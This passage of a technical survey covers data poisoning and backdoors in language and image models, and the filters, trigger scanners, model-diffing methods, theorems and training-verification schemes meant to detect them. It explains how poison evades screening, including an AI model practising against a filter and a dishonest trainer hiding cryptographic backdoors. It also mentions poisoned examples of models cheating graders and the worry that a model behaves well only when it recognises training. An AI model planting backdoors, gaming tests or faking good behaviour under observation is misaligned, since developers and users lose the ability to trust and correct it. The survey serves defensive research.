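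In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave their filters far more help than a real developer would have. Training on their poisoned answers to everyday questions makes a model favor a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, even though the answers never mention it. They told one filter, a language model, exactly how the attack worked and what the subject was, but it found only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A simpler version of this filter found every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word.

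GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 66% of answers about its favourite religion after the informed filter had cleaned the data, compared with 64% after the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model reword every answer lowered this to 44%. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE also failed to stop the attack, but the researchers applied them to representations from a separate, general-purpose text model. The original methods use representations from the network trained on the poison, which might have revealed more.

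This attack needs a much larger share of the data than the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. The main datasets consisted entirely of poison, and a version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. In a separate test, success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned examples. The danger therefore comes mainly from a supplier who provides a whole dataset, and mixing that dataset with plenty of other data should help.

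Attackers can also test their poison against a filter before they use it. In an experiment in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model that could practise against a screening system produced training data that passed the screening and still made a small research model misaligned.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Mixing in clean data does not always help. Clarke and colleagues' German-language experiment showed that clean examples of the same kind as the poison can teach a model to connect the attacker's behaviour with the trigger. This is a problem for filters, because the same poisoned examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another.

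In another of their experiments, the poison consisted of 600 requests to name a bird, each from a user called Michael. The answers were real American bird names that are no longer in use. None of the examples is false or harmful on its own. A model trained only on these examples answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised the figure to 71.9%. The model used to grade the answers classified them as 19th-century somewhat too readily, but it rarely classified answers to other users that way.

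The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under an instruction to do whatever passed the grading program. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. A developer who bought the fully poisoned dataset and tested it by training a model on it alone would probably have accepted it.

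Clarke and colleagues summarise the effect in a formula for the share of the behaviour that the model learns to show when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 give an L of 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

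The formula also suggests that removing poisoned examples still works. If a filter catches 99% of the 5,000 poisoned examples, L falls back to 0.03 despite all the clean data. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula is only a simplified explanation, and the language experiments fine-tuned two small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

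The kind of clean data also matters. In the cheating experiment, general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers only to 9.7%, and mathematics problems did not raise it at all. The riskiest combination is therefore two datasets for the same task from different sources, with a template, tag or similar feature marking the poisoned one. A developer can test such datasets together in the proportions planned for the real run. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising the features that identify each source before mixing the data, though they have not tested whether this prevents the effect.

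## Testing the trained model for a backdoor

A filter may leave some poison in the data, and sometimes nobody has kept the data. The developer can then only examine the trained model. Since an accuracy test misses backdoors, researchers have built tests that search for the trigger or for traces of it in the weights.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes four goals that papers on backdoor defence often conflate. A method can achieve one and fail at the others, so each goal needs its own evidence.

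| Task | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a backdoor exists | A high detection rate on backdoored models and few false alarms on clean ones, including clean models that saw the trigger in training with normal answers |
| Finding one trigger | An input that produces the behaviour on fresh prompts, but not in a comparable clean model |
| Recovering the whole trigger rule | A classifier that is right about fresh triggers and also about fresh inputs that are not triggers, including near misses |
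| Removing the behaviour | The attacker's trigger and its variants stop working, and ordinary performance stays the same |

A developer who finds one trigger has good evidence of a backdoor, but blocking that input may not help much. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers. If the trigger is a rule such as "any request written in a certain style", countless different inputs can activate the backdoor.

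A developer can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a hundred well-chosen clean examples suppressed a backdoor most of the time. But without the real trigger, a developer can't measure whether the backdoor is gone. Detecting a trigger inside the model also doesn't show how to remove the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

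### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019, and many later methods follow its approach, called trigger inversion. The approach assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one class. If a small red square makes the model label any picture "dog", a program should be able to find a small change that does the same. Making the model label every picture "ship" should take a much larger change.

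For each class t, the program searches for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

Σᵢ L(F((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first part is the loss for label t after the program pastes the pattern onto each picture, as in the search for an adversarial patch. Here the program can also change the mask, and the second part penalises large masks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which still uses Neural Cleanse as a test, allows 300 search steps per class and stops early once the model gives class t an average probability of 0.99. The paper also adds a small penalty for ragged masks.

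The developer then compares the mask sizes. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 9, 60, 65, 70, 72, 78, 80, 85, 90 and 95, and the smallest belongs to "dog". The median is 75. The median distance from 75, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation, is 10. The anomaly index is

(75 − 9) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 4.5

The constant 1.4826 scales the result to standard deviations for normally distributed data. If the "dog" mask had size 58, the index would be only 1.1.

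An index above 2 does not establish that a model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, although *BELT* (2023) describes this as the usual reading. About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the middle, but the probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. A model also has several classes that can raise an alarm, so if mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about a fifth of clean ten-class models would have at least one mask more than two standard deviations below the middle.

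Neural Cleanse can also remove a backdoor it finds. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes how the developer puts the reconstructed trigger on held-out pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. This teaches the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger, and also the attacker's trigger if the two are similar enough.

The search can find shortcuts that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) shows, for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 class, a near-perfect "trigger" that looks like an airplane. It also reports that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches the method was designed to catch.

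A small mask may not reproduce a trigger that covers the whole picture. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model with a hard-to-see trigger. The highest anomaly index for any class was 0.81, compared with 1.32 for a clean model, so the backdoored model looked less suspicious than the clean one.

### Why language models are harder to search

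Searching for a backdoor trigger is harder in a language model than in an image classifier, which has a fixed list of possible targets and pixels that the search program can adjust gradually. A language model can produce any text, and its input consists of separate tokens. The program can try every single token, but the number of combinations grows quickly for longer triggers.

For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each, to test methods that search for a backdoor's trigger. The defender in these tests can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean model. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because many strings besides the trigger can make a model comply.

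Testing a list of candidate triggers worked better. The researchers added each candidate to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the list contained the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens, so the test shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list. A real defender could try every one-token trigger, which would require 3.6 million answers for a list of this size. Covering all two-token triggers would require testing 576 million candidates and generating 86 billion answers.

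Triggers that depend on meaning can't be captured in such a list. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a known bad behaviour by looking for internal changes that produce it. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

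Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the list. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, so a tester may be able to extract the trigger from the model. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and it works in four steps.

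The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates text that resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied output.

Next, the method searches for recurring text. It groups outputs that share short character sequences, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

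The scanner then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

score(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the candidate influences the way the model processes those tokens. In the backdoored models, this attention was unusually low for real triggers, as if the model processed the trigger separately. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the probability is concentrated on one reply. D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls when that answer becomes unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance these terms, and penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

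Finally, it tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers and checks whether the candidate makes the replies much more alike. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
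|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. It did not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, one of the trigger's five tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time, and one of the insecure-code models responded to a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger at all. This makes it easier for a tester to find a working trigger, but that trigger can be very different from the attacker's rule.

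The false-alarm result is encouraging but comes from only 13 clean models. If the true rate were 10%, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about a quarter of the time. The 36 detections of fixed-reply backdoors also cover little variety, because all 41 models in that group had the same trigger and the same reply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as assuming no knowledge of the behaviour, which is true of the leakage step but not of the final check. A test for identical replies, for example, would not catch an agent that sends files to a stranger. They also used different weights in the score for the two kinds of backdoor. They suggest that users could add checks for other behaviours.

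For someone worried about outside data, the main doubt is whether the leak would still occur with much less poison. The researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed reply, and trained the models until they stopped improving. A model that has seen 250 poisoned documents among 155 million may not reproduce them so readily. The leak also depends on the model having learned to reproduce prompts, which is where the trigger usually is. Many developers compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers, which would presumably weaken the leak.

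Looking for leaked triggers can also fail when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took 512 free samples from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

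Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, may miss other kinds, and should be one part of a defence. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Someone who controls only the data could attempt this by adding examples that pair phrases similar to the trigger with normal answers. Ordinary clean training may also partly achieve this, as it did when Souly and colleagues' models stopped responding to similar phrases.

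### Comparing the model with its starting point

A developer who fine-tunes a model still has the version from before fine-tuning. Model diffing compares the two to find what training changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several such methods on the same backdoors, all planted in a model with 4 billion weights.

The methods compare weights, internal activations on ordinary text, or the probabilities of the next token. The weight comparison starts from the matrices through which each layer adds information to the model's running internal state. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the change, ΔW, and a standard decomposition breaks the change into directions:

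ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, uᵢ is what the layer now adds when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the four strongest uᵢ from each matrix and translates them into ranked lists of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the model's final output. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

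The researchers planted five backdoors: a fixed reply, remarks about whales after a trigger string, remarks about whales in answers about classical music, compliance with harmful requests, and hostility to one public figure. They trained the compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave twelve settings. In eleven of them, the best weight comparison ranked a word describing the behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words.

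That figure is not a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide whether anything in them is suspicious. The method also has no false-alarm rate, because it doesn't classify models as clean or backdoored. A model fine-tuned for a marine museum would also have "whale" at the top of its list, even without a backdoor.

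To check what the methods were responding to, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, words associated with the backdoor behaviour ranked high only in the backdoored model. But in one version of the compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control model, so their high ranking showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

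The controls mattered even more in the search for triggers. A related method ranks tokens by how sensitive the matrices that read the model's internal state have become to them. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in the controls. The auditor therefore has to try each candidate on clean prompts to see whether it changes the answers. The researchers also tested a version of the leakage step in Microsoft's scanner. It never ranked a trigger token higher than 2,950th, but they scored individual tokens and left out the scanner's other steps, so this was not a test of the whole scanner.

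Each kind of comparison has a weakness that a dishonest trainer could exploit. The table gives the best rank of a whale word for one backdoor.

| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained with a penalty on whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 368 | Beyond 8,000 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, with identical behaviour | 101 | 2 | 1 |
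| Only the matrices that read the internal state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both methods that compare weights and methods that compare activations or outputs. The outlook is better than the table suggests when the pipeline is trusted, because an attacker who can only poison the data cannot add a penalty to the loss, reorder the units or choose which matrices to train.

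A more serious concern for such a developer is that the researchers tested only models for which 20% to 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. If the poison were 0.1% of a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor might not appear among them. The developer would also have no earlier model to compare with if the poison was in the pretraining data.

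In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used less poison and a method that decides whether the model has a backdoor. In their attack, one kind of task, such as writing a short verse, triggers the backdoor and makes the model insert a name or sentence. They added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. Their method first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the old and new models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then collects answers from both models and flags the new one if at least 60% of its answers to one of those tasks share a phrase that the old model never used.

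Across 216 poisoned models, the method was better at detecting backdoors that worked more often, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. It can miss a backdoor that works less than 60% of the time, and it only works if the tester's list of tasks includes the right one. A repeated phrase is also easier to spot than a harmful command whose wording changes every time.

### Whether poisoning can plant a secret rule

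Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned data to plant a backdoor whose triggers work like digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can validly produce. Such a backdoor might place a fundamental limit on all of these tests, because the attacker could produce new triggers at will and no defender could work out the rule that the triggers follow.

Let the trigger rule V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker gives the training program a sample S of inputs x, each labeled V(x). For a language model, the label determines whether the example shows the attacker's reply or a normal one. Nothing else in training may depend on V, and the inputs must come from the same distribution D as the inputs used to judge the backdoor.

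Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko counts the installation as successful only if it meets two conditions:

- Pr[B(M, x) = 0 | V(x) = 1] ≤ ε₁, so the backdoor seldom misses a trigger.
- Pr[B(M, x) = 1 | V(x) = 0] ≤ ε₀, so it seldom fires on anything else.

Proving that a model has a backdoor requires testing it on inputs with and without the trigger. A model that gives the attacker's reply to every input has a perfect attack success rate, but it has not learned to give that reply only when the trigger is present.

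The lemma is that a training program that installs V is also a learner of V. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

In words, train a model on the sample, run it on x and see whether the backdoor fires. This procedure takes labelled examples and returns a classifier, which is all that a learning algorithm does. It got its information about V only from S. Its errors are exactly the backdoor's misses and false firings, so

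Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

If half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails to fire on 10% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong 6% of the time.

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training program and get an equally good classifier. If no efficient program can learn a rule, no efficient training program can install it from labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

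### Experiments with an easy and a hard rule

Kaneko tested this with two trigger rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and each rule used a secret only the attacker knew. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

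The attacker trained one copy of each model to give a fixed reply to triggers. The defender trained another copy on the same number of labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a list was a trigger. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that activated the backdoor and the share of other inputs that did not. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows the ranges across the four models with 10,000 triggers.

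| Rule | Attacker, fresh inputs | Defender, fresh inputs | Attacker, own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Hard | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. One fired on 30% of fresh triggers and 30% of other inputs, so its response to triggers was not evidence of even a weak backdoor. With the easy rule, attacker and defender both improved as the number of examples grew. With only ten triggers, both were close to guessing.

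The lemma guarantees success only for a defender who repeats the attacker's training. In the experiment, a defender who trained a somewhat different classifier did almost as well. The experiment is weaker evidence about cryptography, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security. But the hard rule was hard to learn with the kind of training that language models use, which is the kind that matters here.

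A second experiment used rules that required up to ten different strings to appear together. Kaneko looked for the smallest sample, from 30 to 10,000 examples, that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker's typical sample was either the same size as the defender's or roughly a third as large. A third experiment used published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns of words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

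### What the defender still needs

The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, and getting them is the difficult part. Kaneko suggests collecting them through adversarial testing or after an incident. If one request in a million contains a trigger, a company would have to search about 250 million requests to collect 250 triggers. If the attacker is saving the backdoor for a single occasion, the logs will contain no triggers before then.

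Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the examples. This defender used an existing trigger-inversion program to propose likely triggers, and labelled each by whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's reply. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took about one step more data, and with ten strings most runs failed. But the program searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact reply, which someone testing a model for unknown behaviour wouldn't know.

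A defender who can recognise the attacker's reply also has less need of the theorem, because the suspect model is itself a classifier for the rule. Running it on an input shows whether the backdoor fires. Either kind of classifier can judge an input it is given, but it doesn't produce triggers. The theorem means that learning can recover any rule that poisoning can install, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first trigger.

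A developer with a trusted pipeline meets the theorem's other requirements more easily than an outside auditor does. They can read the weights and know exactly how training worked. If they kept the training data, they also have the attacker's sample, though they don't know which examples belong to it. A filter that identified those examples would supply the labelled triggers that the theorem assumes. Repeating the training would take little compute for a small fine-tuned model and a great deal for a large pretrained one.

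The theorem also leaves out some poisoning attacks. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be judged, which excludes poison optimised against the rule. The altered dog pictures of Turner and colleagues seem to fall outside it, because the attacker changes the training pictures in a way that the later triggered pictures don't share. So does the pretraining attack of Hu and colleagues, in which ordinary prose planted a behaviour that later appeared in a command-line agent. Neither attack was meant to hide a cryptographic rule, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that does, but the proof doesn't rule out hiding one with these kinds of poison.

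### If the attacker could choose the function directly

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker who doesn't have to work through training. They describe a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f with answers 0 or 1. Chance then picks a trigger x* from D, and the attacker chooses a second function f* that gives a different answer on x* but satisfies

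Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

for ordinary inputs x. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must tell which it is. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing it, they could swap the roles of original and backdoored function, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can learn a new function from the given function's answers on random inputs, and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable, much as in the certified vote of Levine and Feizi. The defender's best chance of success is about

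1 − c·d·ε

where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions and c is a constant. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the chance of error is on the order of one in a thousand. For large neural networks, d is so large that the formula says little.

When computing time is limited, whether the defender can win depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can learn every function in the class, an efficient defender can win. For the class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient defender can do much better than guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide whether it contains a special case for x*.

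| | Kaneko | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the backdoor gets into the model | Through the labels of training examples | The attacker writes the function |
| What sets it off | Any input that satisfies a rule | One input picked at random |
| What the defender must do | Learn the rule from labelled triggers | Judge one input while the model is in use |
| Whether cryptography can protect the backdoor | No | Yes, if the class of functions is rich enough |

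The two results are compatible because a dishonest trainer can choose the function that the finished model computes, while someone who only contributes labelled examples can't. That control may let the trainer plant a cryptographic backdoor that no test of the weights would find.

Christiano and colleagues also show that a defender can sometimes defend against a backdoor without learning the function. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests applied to the suspicious input, because a tree of limited size can treat a very rare input differently only after an unusually long series. They call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computed its answer, and they hope for similar methods for other kinds of model.

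Their motive was a related worry, that a model might behave well only while it recognises signs of being in training. They point out that the developer could then examine the whole training process as well as the finished model. Even in their cryptographic example, a defender who knew the key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. A developer who keeps the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of a training run therefore has information that tests of the finished weights don't use.

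## Checking that the training pipeline deserves to be trusted

Records of a training run help only if they describe what happened. A developer who rents computers, pays someone else to train the model or employs a large team cannot assume they do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there may be no practical way to detect a dishonest trainer's backdoor by testing the finished model.

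### A backdoor that needs a valid signature

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate. The company then secretly tells paying applicants which minor digits to change in their applications so that the model approves them.

The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The signer uses a secret key to turn a message m into a signature σ, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check that σ belongs to m. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

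The dishonest trainer divides each input into a main part, m, and its least important digits, z. In a CIFAR-10 picture, z could be the lowest bit of each of the 3,072 colour values, and changing it would alter each value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The trainer then builds a signature check into the network, alongside the ordinary classifier h:

- If z is a valid signature of m, the network gives the attacker's answer.
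- Otherwise, it gives the answer h(m, z).

To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with σ. A tester who can only try inputs and read the answers will not find it, because finding even one input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. Applicants who have bought altered applications cannot work out how to alter others.

Reading the weights does not help a tester find a working trigger either, but it may reveal the network's signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. This backdoor is therefore undetectable only to testers who are limited to the model's outputs.

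Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. If the attacker did this to the whole network, the bank would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the attacker would presumably need to protect only the signature check.

The bank could still disable the backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. The noise destroys a signature hidden in the lowest digits. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make bigger changes.

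### Tampering only with the random numbers

In their second result, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The model is a small network that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The answer is +1 or −1, which might stand for "approve" or "refuse". The program draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights wᵢ.

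The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding the same k to any input reverses the sign of every term. A sum of 3.2 becomes about −3.2, and the answer flips.

Without knowing k, telling the vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. No efficient test can therefore detect the backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

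The proof covers this network and a similar one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Most modern networks also start from random weights but then train all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive that. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because someone who sees the same application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Kaneko's theorem does not rule out either backdoor, since it assumes that the trigger rule enters training only through the labels.

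### Who chooses the random numbers

Suppose the bank demands proof that the company ran the prescribed code on the prescribed data. The company could supply a genuine proof and still deliver a backdoored model by manipulating the random choices made during training. Verification must therefore cover those choices too, and someone the attacker does not control must choose them. Publishing them after the run is not enough, because manipulated choices look normal.

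Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions. The bank can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe as long as one server is honest.

The order of the training examples needs the same protection. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a trainer can push the weights in a chosen direction by reordering honest data. They propose calculating the random seed from the data:

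s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character of one example changes both completely. The trainer can still try up to 4.3 billion values of r and keep the result that suits them best. But the backdoor in the random numbers works only if every gᵢ fits the same secret vector, and trying different seeds should practically never achieve that.

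This method does not work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. A developer who trains in-house can get similar protection by having one person finish the script and the data before another person supplies the seed.

### Signed data and checkpoints

The easiest checks use hashes and signatures to reveal whether a file has been replaced. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format in which one signature can cover the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal an altered chat template. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

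Signatures are also useful inside a company. If employees sign every change they make to the data, in a log that nobody can rewrite, the developer knows who changed each input as well as who had access to it. But signatures do not link one file to another, so a signed dataset and a signed checkpoint do not show that the checkpoint was trained on that dataset.

### Replaying parts of a run

To connect the data with the checkpoint, a verifier can repeat some of the training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. The trainer hands over a transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and checkpoints from regular intervals. The verifier picks an interval, retrains from the checkpoint at its start and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the trainer reported Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ and the verifier arrived at Ŵᵢ, the error is

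‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

or the distance between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved. The error is seldom exactly zero even if everyone is honest, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to hide a change among them.

Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A language model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on, so its loss on that text falls below its loss on comparable new text. In a true transcript, this gap is largest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text. The verifier can check this on 1% of the data, and invented checkpoints fail the test.

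The memory test cannot find data that the trainer left out of the transcript. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to a single interval of a GPT-2 training run. The test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that interval, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy.

Smaller additions would escape, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. The experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest how small an addition could be, since four batches of pure poison taught a partly trained model to switch languages. If a dishonest trainer slips in four such steps and the verifier replays a random 1% of all steps, the chance of catching at least one is

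1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

The verifier would have to replay about 53% of the run to have a 95% chance of detection. Spot checks are much better at catching a trainer who skips a large part of the work to save money.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every training step. Software running beside the training program signs a record of the step's data and of short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Each step's starting fingerprint must match the previous step's final one, which makes it hard to alter the model between steps. They then replay randomly chosen steps to check that each followed the declared rule.

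Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a company that pays a provider to post-train its model. A committee replays random intervals of the training and compares gradients instead of weights. To decide how much mismatch to tolerate, they first ran the same training honestly on different processors. No attack succeeded against their system in their tests, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, which got past each of three older methods in at least one setting. They do not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, or changes too small to show in the gradients.

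| Method | Starting weights | Tested on | Reported cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Calculated from the data and the trainer's number r | Language models with up to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replays | Access to the data, weights and code |
| Liu and Sharma | The verifier has a copy | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Logging software that the trainer cannot forge or alter |
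| Su and colleagues | The model's owner publishes them | Post-training of language, image and diffusion models | 14.3% more computation | An honest majority on the committee |

In Liu and Sharma's method, the verifier should generate the starting weights or require that they come from a seed the trainer could not control. A copy of the starting weights is not enough if the trainer chose them.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a protected part of the processor to check training. This protected hardware creates the starting weights and recomputes a random selection of the steps that an untrusted graphics processor carries out. The verifier has to trust the protected hardware.

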